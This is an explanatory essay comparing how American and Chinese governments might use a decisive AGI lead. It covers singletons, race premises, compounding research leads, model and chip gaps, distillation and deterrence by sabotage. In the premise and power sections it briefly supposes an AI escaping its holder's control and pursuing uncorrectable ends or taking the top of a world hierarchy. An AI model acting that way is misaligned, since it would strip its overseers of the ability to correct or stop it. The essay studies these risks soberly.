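# Would a Western-led AGI be used differently from one held by a rival state?

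## What the question asks and the steps for answering it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Many of those trying to build it expect it to bring enormous power to whoever controls it. They often conclude from this that if someone is going to hold overwhelming AI power, a Western democracy would be better than a rival autocracy, which nearly always means China. On this view, a Western government would use that power to protect liberal institutions (meaning elections, independent courts, a free press, individual rights and legal limits on those who govern), while China's rulers would use it for coercion, making others comply by force or the threat of it, at home or abroad.

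Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, makes the claim at length in *2028* (2026). It argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for its use, and that democratically elected governments should have this responsibility. Its main worry is that powerful AI may let autocrats watch and repress people without the human enforcers they have always needed. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest single risk the technology poses. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear to 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, more policymakers in Washington came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance.

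Some people who talk about winning mean only market share. David Sacks, while he was the Trump White House's AI czar, described victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. Someone can hope for that without thinking that any country will dominate the others. The claim has also been useful to people who make it. Lobbyists against SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, warned that it would let China take the lead. That is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't refute it.

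### What overwhelming power would mean

The extreme case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

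The definition leaves open what sort of agency a singleton is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a single moral code that spread everywhere because its followers rewarded one another and policed everyone else. A singleton can also contain many different people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a Western singleton would differ from a Chinese one.

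The main reason to want such an agency is that it could solve coordination problems. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the reasoning of people who favour an AI race as a table of payoffs. Two powers each choose whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3 units of benefit. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each power gets more by racing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Only the ordering of the numbers matters, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the real situation fits it. Where it does fit, an agency above both powers that could enforce a halt would leave each of them better off.

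Bostrom's list of such problems includes arms races and a scramble to colonise space that would use up shared resources. It also includes a case that fits awkwardly with the Western claim, in which a single state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources for itself. He grants that the winner might become a singleton, but adds that a singleton established beforehand could have led to a fairer distribution. Two singletons might be equally good at ending an arms race but produce very different worlds, depending on whether one party imposed the arrangement or many agreed to it.

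The danger of a bad singleton is that it could be permanent. When an ordinary state goes bad, the damage is limited because competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, its people emigrate, inventions arrive from elsewhere, and better-run societies give its reformers a model. A singleton has nothing outside it, so none of these limits applies. Surveillance and other security technologies might also let it stop any internal challenge before it starts, in which case, Bostrom writes, it could be "perpetually stable". Lock-in is the general term for an arrangement of power that can no longer be reversed from inside or outside.

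In this debate, the usual route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough for its owner to dominate the world. The term comes from Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct how AGI is supposed to produce such an advantage. AGI systems take over most or all labour. Large groups of them speed up the economy and research, including AI research, so that each generation helps to build the next (an "intelligence explosion"). Economic and technological superiority then turns into military superiority. Superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, may emerge somewhere along this path.

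A state with a decisive advantage might not form a singleton, because it could decline to use its lead or lose it before acting. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states now live in anarchy, in the international relations sense of having no authority above them, and that a state with a decisive advantage could turn this anarchy into hierarchy. They add that a superintelligence that escaped control might take the top place in that hierarchy itself.

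The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The White House said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders wanted humans involved in any military decisions that "SI" makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His use of the term did not mean that machines beyond the best human minds already existed.

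### Who the holder would be

The holder is the person, company, government or coalition that the most powerful AI is supposed to obey. "The West" is a label that fits at least four different holders, and they would face very different limits.

The first is a company. Private firms build the leading American models, and some people are content with that. A commenter under the essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* would rather risk having the heads of AI laboratories in control than the Chinese Communist Party. The essay's author replies that a government would not leave near-superintelligence in private hands, just as it would not have left the first atomic bomb there.

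Another commenter thinks it is naive to expect an American victory to put "democracy" in charge, because it would empower whoever was president at the time, a person already selected for seeking power. The most extreme form of this danger is an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group uses AI instead of human supporters to seize power.

The third possible holder, and the one most defenders of the claim have in mind, is a government bound by law, whose legislature, courts and voters can still refuse its demands. The fourth is a coalition of democracies, such as the "entente" proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It is unclear how much say the allies would have, because every frontier laboratory is in the United States in the favourable scenario that Anthropic sketches for 2028. A coalition seems the safest holder only because several governments would have to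 consent.

Arguments about China and America often confuse a country's people, leaders and institutions. In the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant points out that another is comparing the values of the American people with the conduct of China's leaders. A fair argument would compare leaders with leaders and institutions with institutions.

It also has to specify who is supposed to benefit. The person who opened that discussion is neither American nor Chinese, and wants to know what life as a non-citizen would be like under each. An American can want an American victory purely out of national interest. The moral version of the claim is more demanding because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, it requires one side's victory to be much better for the world.

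The meaning of "losing" is also unsettled. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery separates three possible fears: that China would overthrow Western governments, that its wealth and prestige would lead other countries to copy its system, and that it would make its own regime safe from being overthrown by the West. He thinks the first fear is unfounded. The third is an odd reason to worry about coercion, since the West would be doing the coercing in that case.

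### Five premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing. AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not brings a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or probably will. They wrote these for an argument from national interest. The claim about a Western holder needs a somewhat different set:

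1. One holder can gain a decisive lead.
2. The AI will obey that holder.
3. A Western holder has better aims than its rival.
4. The restraints on a Western holder will survive the power it gains.
5. Trying to be first does not cost more than it gains.

If the first premise is false, there is no overwhelming power to allocate, and losing the race would be much less frightening, because the other nations could jointly resist the winner and might catch up in time. Critics dispute this premise. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, argues that general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and that electricity took decades to transform armies. One of his readers objects, with some justification, that he gives too little weight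 to AI that speeds up its own improvement.

If the second premise fails, the AI pursues ends that its holder did not choose and cannot correct, and the holder's character no longer matters. This loss of control may even change which of the two countries ranks higher. *China won't win the AI race* raises the possibility that a party preoccupied with keeping power would act sooner against a rogue AI than a government reluctant to interfere with private firms.

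Most of the public argument is about the third premise, which Anthropic supports largely by citing the Party's record, including automated surveillance in Xinjiang. People easily confuse this premise with the fourth. A government can have good aims in the year it wins and a different leader four years later. It may also no longer need the officials and soldiers who could once refuse an order. Anthropic's point about human enforcers applies more widely than the company allows. The need for willing subordinates also restrains elected governments, so if AI frees the Chinese leadership from that need, it could free an American president from it too.

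All four could be true and racing could still be a mistake. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: being overtaken by the rival, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI. It is also unclear whether China is racing. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards AGI. If these documents reflect what Beijing is doing, an American push to build AGI first might prompt China to start competing.

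An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose that racing raises the chance of a decisive lead going to a Western holder instead of a Chinese one by 10 percentage points, and that the AI has a 50% chance of obeying. Call the difference in value between the two resulting worlds *D*. The expected gain from racing is then 0.10 × 0.50 × *D*, or 5% of *D*. If no decisive lead is possible, or the AI obeys nobody, the gain is zero. If Western aims are no better, or the restraints collapse and leave the two holders equally bad, *D* is zero. And if racing adds more than five percentage points to the chance of a disaster as bad as *D* is good, it does net harm even if the other premises hold.

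So the argument needs every premise, though none has to be certain. The first four support only a preference about who should hold the power, and the fifth is needed to support a policy of racing. Refuting one premise would not establish the opposite claim. For example, someone who concludes that an American president would escape every restraint does not yet have a reason to hope for a Chinese victory.

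### A longer lead or a shorter one

Most of the decisions that anyone faces affect how long after the United States China would reach AGI, rather than which of the two has it. One participant in the *Why Should I Assume* discussion suggests comparing an American lead of 6 to 12 months with one of 3 to 6 months. Similarly, American models lead by 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario, while Chinese models are only a few months behind in its bad one. Anthropic puts the present American lead at several months at least, and Asia Society puts it at two or three. The disputed policies, especially chip controls, mostly change the length of the lead. Safety rules may barely affect it, since Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* judges their effect so small that its direction is uncertain.

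Another six months of lead could be decisive if AI improves itself so fast that a few months open an unbridgeable gap. Otherwise, their value depends on how the leader uses them. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks supporters of racing what America would do if it got AGI a year before China and China responded with an emergency programme of its own. America could sabotage that programme by hacking, bomb it, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until the rival systems arrive. He does not think asking the AGIs for a plan is a serious answer, since they may only suggest an option their owners have already refused. *Contain and verify*, by a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, similarly argues that getting AGI first, even safely, does not end the contest.

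Anthropic agrees that the AI race has no finish line. It thinks a long lead would give democracies time to set rules and leverage to get Beijing to negotiate. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes outcomes safer, and he expects tighter chip controls to damage the cooperation that Anthropic says it wants.

Hacking and bombing would both be forms of disarming, which means removing a rival's ability to pose a threat, whether by using force or sabotage or by compelling it to surrender its weapons and AI projects. Licensing the technology to Beijing would be a form of bargaining. Another option is containment, which leaves the rival in place but denies it the means to catch up or to do harm outside its borders. The choice matters for the original claim because disarming is coercion on the largest scale, and a Western holder that needed it to stay dominant would be doing abroad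 what it was supposed to prevent. American policy in late 2026 combines mild containment with bargaining. In the week of November's Trump–Xi meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, while The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for the two governments to share testing methods and alert each other to serious AI incidents.

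The first step is to test whether a decisive lead is possible, because the rest of the claim presupposes it. The second is to consider the American and Chinese governments as holders of AGI, and whether liberal institutions would still restrain a Western holder. The third is to ask whether the holder could disarm its rivals and then whether it could contain them, since a holder that could easily disarm them would have little need for containment. The fourth is to ask whether the AGI would obey its holder. This is the claim's second premise, but it can wait because one can grant it for the sake of argument while judging the politics. The last step is to weigh the downsides of racing, which requires an estimate of what winning would be worth.

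## Whether one state could gain a decisive lead

America's lead of a few months in AI is unlikely to let it dominate China if both countries' AI keeps improving at the same steady pace. People who expect a decisive lead think the pace will change once AI can do AI research.

### How a small lead could grow

Suppose that AI capability doubles every 4 months in both the United States and China, and that China is 4 months behind. American AI is then twice as capable as Chinese AI, and remains so as long as the pace does not change. Now suppose that AI becomes good enough to do most AI research, and that research then runs 10 times faster. The American laboratories reach this threshold 4 months before the Chinese laboratories, and in those 4 months they make as much progress as they would once have made in 40. That is 10 doublings, so the American lead grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of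 1,024.

The Chinese laboratories then speed up too. Both sides now double about every 12 days, so the ratio stops growing but doesn't shrink. China is still 4 calendar months behind, so a chart of "months behind" would show no change from the start.

More generally, if the lead is *L* months, the doubling time is *d* months and research becomes *s* times faster, the leader is 2^(*s* × *L* ÷ *d*) times as capable when the follower reaches the threshold. With a doubling time of 4 months, the ratios come out as follows:

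| Research speed past the threshold | 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Twice as fast | 1.4 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 times as fast | 5.7 | 1,024 | about 185,000 |

Small changes in the assumptions change the results enormously, so the largest figures are not forecasts. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. But it doesn't depend on a sudden jump. If research speeds up gradually and China reaches each stage 4 months after America, the American advantage at any moment is the progress America made in the previous 4 months, which grows as research accelerates.

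Research also has to stay fast. Each advance makes AI a better researcher but uses up some of the easier discoveries, so progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months, each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each new doubling takes 1.2 times as much work as the last. The second doubling then takes 3.2 months and the third about 2.6, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches a physical limit. If the two numbers were swapped, the second doubling would take 5 months and the third more than 6. Nobody knows either number with much confidence.

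The supply of chips may be the nearest physical limit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that laboratories with less compute, the processing power that chips provide, find it harder to run experiments. A laboratory with a million automated researchers but no extra chips would produce ideas faster than it could test them.

### Why capability is not military power

Capability measures record things like correct answers or the length of the tasks a model can finish. A model that can handle tasks 1,024 times as long does not give its owner a proportional increase in missiles, because someone still has to turn its ideas into working weapons, make them in quantity and train people to use them.

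Armed forces are slow to adopt even software. According to Asia Society, a model can need more than 12 months to get American accreditation for national security use, and reports suggest that the military planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. Most estimates put America's AI lead over China at less time than accreditation can take.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation. It distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps with new drones or a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic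 monopoly" could defeat the deterrents as well. A lead could therefore allow a great deal of coercion without being decisive.

AI capability gives a state power most directly through cyberattacks, because they need no factories. China's best models have been well behind in this area. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, attack a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best completed it in 6 and 7 attempts out of 10. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so about 20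 times. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results don't show that a model could disable a well-guarded power grid.

### The gap in models and chips

Most careful estimates of the gap work by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, run their own comparisons. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones by the length of task they can complete. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, covers Mozilla's report. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also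 in Tom's Hardware, covers a more recent comparison by Epoch AI.

| Source | Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | From 2023, with models up to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
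| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber only | Model of June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Reported November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its figure compares open and closed models rather than countries. It is still a rough guide to China's position because most Chinese laboratories publish their models. Epoch AI also finds a four-month gap between open and closed models since January 2026.

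These estimates probably understate the American lead because they are based on release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, and it adds two months to the lead to account for this. Asia Society gives no method for its estimate of two or three months, which is well below the others.

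Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in months are more informative than percentage differences in test scores, because when two models both get most questions right, a few points can hide a large difference in what they can do. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence based its October figure of 3% on a set of tests called LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7% earlier in the year, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). By late November, however, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which also combines several tests. That index had recently changed its methods and added tests on which Chinese models do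 worse.

Even those estimates measure how long ago America had what China has now, not how long China will need to match what America has now. The two are equal while progress is steady, but not when the leader speeds up. In the worked example, the leader was at the follower's current level 4 months ago, but a follower still working at the old speed would need 40 months to reach the leader's current level.

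The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. ChinaTalk relays an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole, and adds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. IFP calculates that the chip advantage alone should put America about 13 months ahead, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past.

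Much of the missing time may be due to distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had caught three Chinese companies using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. By September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation. IFP thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, though it has little evidence for this. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

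China's two ways of making up for its shortage of chips, overseas compute and distillation, both became harder to use in the autumn. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is late, partly because of better defences against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. The delays may be temporary, and Zhipu has already released GLM-5.4, which it claims can match models three or four times its size.

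### Whether acceleration has begun

American models improved much faster on Epoch AI's index after mid-2024. The score rose by about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 24 points in the 17 months to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. AI is also doing more of the work inside the laboratories. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. Because AI research is mostly software work, coding agents can help build their successors.

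Rising scores could be an early sign of self-sustaining acceleration, but a new training method or a bigger budget could also produce them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that investment in AI training doubled every year for nearly a decade, so faster progress at a laboratory that is also spending more does not show that its AI is causing the progress.

Up to September, followers seemed to be taking less time to match each American model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if American research were already compounding out of China's reach. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. There have been signs of a wider gap since September, but the new chip rule and the defences against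 distillation are a simpler explanation than compounding research.

AI is speeding up some AI research, but public comparisons don't show the runaway process that a decisive lead would need. These comparisons cover only released models, so they would be slow to show it.

### Why a lead might not last

Followers can copy much of the leader's work. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, they can buy older training data at a fraction of its original price and use methods that others have already tested. Anthropic says its new defences may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers offer access to Claude through proxies outside China. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its coding work, since customers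 still see the code and each action the model takes. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese company has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from that company.

However, a follower that relies on copying stays behind the leader, and it can copy only what the leader exposes. In the worked example, the leader could keep its best research model to itself for 4 months. The follower would then have nothing new to distil while the ratio goes from 2 to 1,024.

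A lead would be less likely to survive theft. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would close the gap in capability at once. Asia Society cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it doubts that anyone can keep software secret. But a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's chips could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. In a contest between automated researchers, that would still be a serious disadvantage, though far smaller than a factor of 1,024.

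Another objection is that countries gain power by using AI widely, so it matters little who has the best model. China is strong in adoption. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which cheap open models win users, whose use helps improve the models and attracts more users. By March, developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wide use brings wealth and influence, and over a decade it could matter more than having the best model. But it protects a country less well against a rival that does a decade's research in a year and applies it first to a few military uses.

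China also has an advantage in manufacturing. According to Asia Society, it accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. If the country leading in AI designs a new weapon, the country with more factories may be able to build it sooner and in greater numbers. Advanced chips are currently the scarcest input for AI. Robots and power stations can't replace them, and Epoch AI finds China more exposed than America to disruption of the chip supply. But factories matter more later, when a state tries to turn its lead in AI into military power. An American lead in research and a Chinese lead in production could therefore leave neither country dominant.

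In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND strategist Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no state would suddenly break away and there would be no single moment at which one side wins. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for intelligence alone to master quickly, that scientific discoveries need validation, and that goods need factories.

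AI progress will probably be uneven, but one state could still gain a decisive lead. A lead can grow gradually as well as by crossing a threshold, and a state might need superiority in only a few fields, such as cyberattack and weapons design, to coerce other states. A stronger reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive is the delay between research and its use. If turning research into power takes years, a state that is months behind has time to respond, unless the leader uses that time to stop it.

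AI companies lose their leads within weeks, while on Epoch AI's index every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. People who say that leads in AI never last often cite how quickly the rankings change, but those changes can leave a country's lead intact. Kimi K3 was the third most capable model in the world in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The models that overtook it were all American.

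### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would try to stop a lead from becoming decisive. A state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. Since each state knows this, none dares to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

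For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project, distinguish it from ordinary development, and sabotage it before it can defend itself. The victim must then treat the sabotage as a limited act rather than the start of a war.

Mazarr doubts all of this, arguing that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies partly on quieter methods, such as cyberattacks that spoil training runs. But a cyberattack might only delay the project, so the saboteur would have to break in repeatedly while the target improved its defences.

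He also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, and no intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. To address these problems, the strategy proposes making data centres more transparent and having governments tell one another in advance how they would escalate. But it lists watching rival projects and agreeing on thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution.

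Timing may be the weakest point of deterrence by sabotage. A state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could use it to block the attack, so the threat of sabotage gives it a reason to hurry and to hide its progress. In the worked example, rivals have at most 4 months to notice the acceleration, agree on what it means and act. American companies already keep models to themselves for that long. Transparency would help only if inspectors could see how fast research was going inside the laboratory, which is much harder than counting buildings.

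Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence held because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM relies on the first strike to keep order, and he and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to place data centres far from cities, which would limit deaths from an attack, and they accept that the arrangement needs careful upkeep. Remote sites seem unlikely to calm a government that believed it had just lost its last chance to avoid subjugation.

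Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that America hide, disperse and harden its own. This would remove the visibility and easy targets that MAIM depends on. He can accept that because he doesn't expect a sudden lead that anyone would need to stop. Someone who thinks research could soon run 10 times faster has more reason to want the threat of sabotage, but also more reason to doubt that sabotage would come in time.

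### Signs of a decisive or an eroding lead

The most useful thing to track is how long China takes to match particular American models. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese models to match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that first raised serious national security concerns, about six months after it appeared. If each new American model takes longer to match than the one before, and looser chip rules or further distillation don't reverse the trend, the lead is growing as the worked example describes. Stronger warning signs would be American laboratories making faster progress without more chips or staff, or holding back their best models for longer while using them for research.

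China's next large training runs will show whether it can do without American chips. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for this in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Zhipu and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. If they can train models close to the American frontier on those systems, America's chip advantage is eroding. Moonshot relies more on overseas data centres, and one person with knowledge of the company thinks its Kimi K4 model could slip to the middle of 2027. A much longer delay would suggest that the chip shortage is starting to outweigh China's skill at following American labs.

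Neither kind of evidence would show that a state had turned its lead in models into power over other states. Signs of that would be new weapons going from design to use in months instead of years, and cyberattacks that work against defended networks.

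## How the American and Chinese governments compare as holders

How much it matters which state gains a decisive lead depends on how differently the American and Chinese governments would use it. People who disagree about this are often answering different questions. Some ask whether a government imprisons its critics, others whether it bombs foreigners, and others whether a bad leader can be removed. A government can do well on one of these and badly on another. The answer also depends on who is asking, since nearly four in five people are citizens of neither country.

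### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published *2028* in May 2026 to persuade American policymakers to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promote American AI abroad. It describes one version of 2028 in which policymakers do this and another in which they don't.

In the good scenario, American companies supply AI to most of the world, and Chinese companies compete only in a few autocracies. American laboratories make another advance as large as Mythos, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The lead deters aggression and attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and the coalition that sets rules for the technology.

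In the bad scenario, China's models are slightly weaker than America's, but its economy and armed forces adopt them faster. Chinese hackers get into more of the infrastructure of the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, where cheap models that are good enough win customers and give the Chinese Communist Party influence.

Anthropic's two scenarios compare an America that is far ahead of China with one that is barely ahead. Neither includes a China that dominates the world or an American government that misuses its position, so the scenarios don't show which government would be the better holder of overwhelming power. Anthropic's argument on that question rests on what the Chinese Communist Party already does.

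### How each government treats its own citizens

The most serious evidence against the Chinese government comes from Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. According to Anthropic, state security agencies there have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, which allows repression on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. The Chinese Communist Party also uses AI to censor speech and pursue dissidents across the country. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thinks the police state in Xinjiang is worse than anything the United States has done to its own citizens. That judgement is fair if it is limited to the present, but not if it covers American history, which includes slavery.

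Another participant cites Hong Kong. China promised Britain by treaty that the city would keep its freedoms, then suppressed the mass protests of 2019 and imposed a national security law the following year. The Party broke a formal commitment that nobody could enforce, and a holder of AGI with a decisive lead could make many promises that others would be equally unable to enforce.

Even Panickssery, who thinks fears of Chinese conquest are unfounded, describes China as having no independent judiciary, no private ownership of land, and a ruling party that explicitly rejects limits on government.

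*China won't win the AI race*, an essay by a citizen of an American ally, takes Anthropic's list of the Chinese Communist Party's abuses and offers a parallel sentence about the White House. According to the essay, the White House uses AI to help break international law, fight illegal wars and hack foreign governments and companies, and has shown openness to mass surveillance. Most of the victims in that sentence are foreigners, so it is evidence that America uses AI aggressively abroad, but much weaker evidence that America represses its own people as China does.

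Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not assume that the American government will restrain itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he wants absolute prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda by democratic governments, apparently because he doubts that elections are enough protection.

How each government treats its own people can also matter to citizens of third countries, because repression can cross borders. Anthropic says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. China has also pursued critics abroad. *China's foreign election interference* (von Sydow, 2024) reports that China's main intelligence agency targeted the Canadian member of parliament Michael Chong with intimidation after he sponsored a motion calling Chinese policies in Xinjiang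 genocidal.

The American government's reach is mainly financial. It has imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert on the Palestinian territories. *China won't win the AI race* describes a scenario in which an American government uses AI to apply such sanctions automatically to anyone whose activism or opinions it dislikes. The scenario is speculative, but this kind of coercion would need no troops, and an American court might do little to prevent it if the target were a foreigner.

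### Autocracy at home and aggression abroad

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* warns about the risks of powerful AI, including the risk that autocracies get it first. In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in Current Affairs, Nathan Robinson replies that Amodei confuses being autocratic with being aggressive. Robinson argues that "autocratic" describes how a state governs its own people, whereas foreigners need to know whether it poses a threat beyond its borders. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI-enabled repression.

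Robinson thinks the United States is far more aggressive than China. His recent examples are the capture of Venezuela's president, the killing of suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean, efforts to change the governments of Iran and Cuba, and the threat to take Greenland by force. Greenland belongs to Denmark, a NATO member, so even allies can't assume that the United States will never threaten them.

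The distinction is sound, because the Party's repression of Uyghurs does not show that it would conquer the world. But Robinson then calls China "a far more rational and trustworthy actor on the global stage" with little evidence. A list of American wars does not show what China would do with comparable power.

Panickssery points out that China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has over 700. China's only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea. It spends 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, half the American share, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It has settled most of its border disputes in central and south-east Asia peacefully, often accepting the smaller part of the contested land. Panickssery also thinks China lacks a missionary ideology. The Americans and the Soviets both intervened abroad to spread their systems, whereas China, in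 Henry Kissinger's account, does not claim that its institutions suit anyone else.

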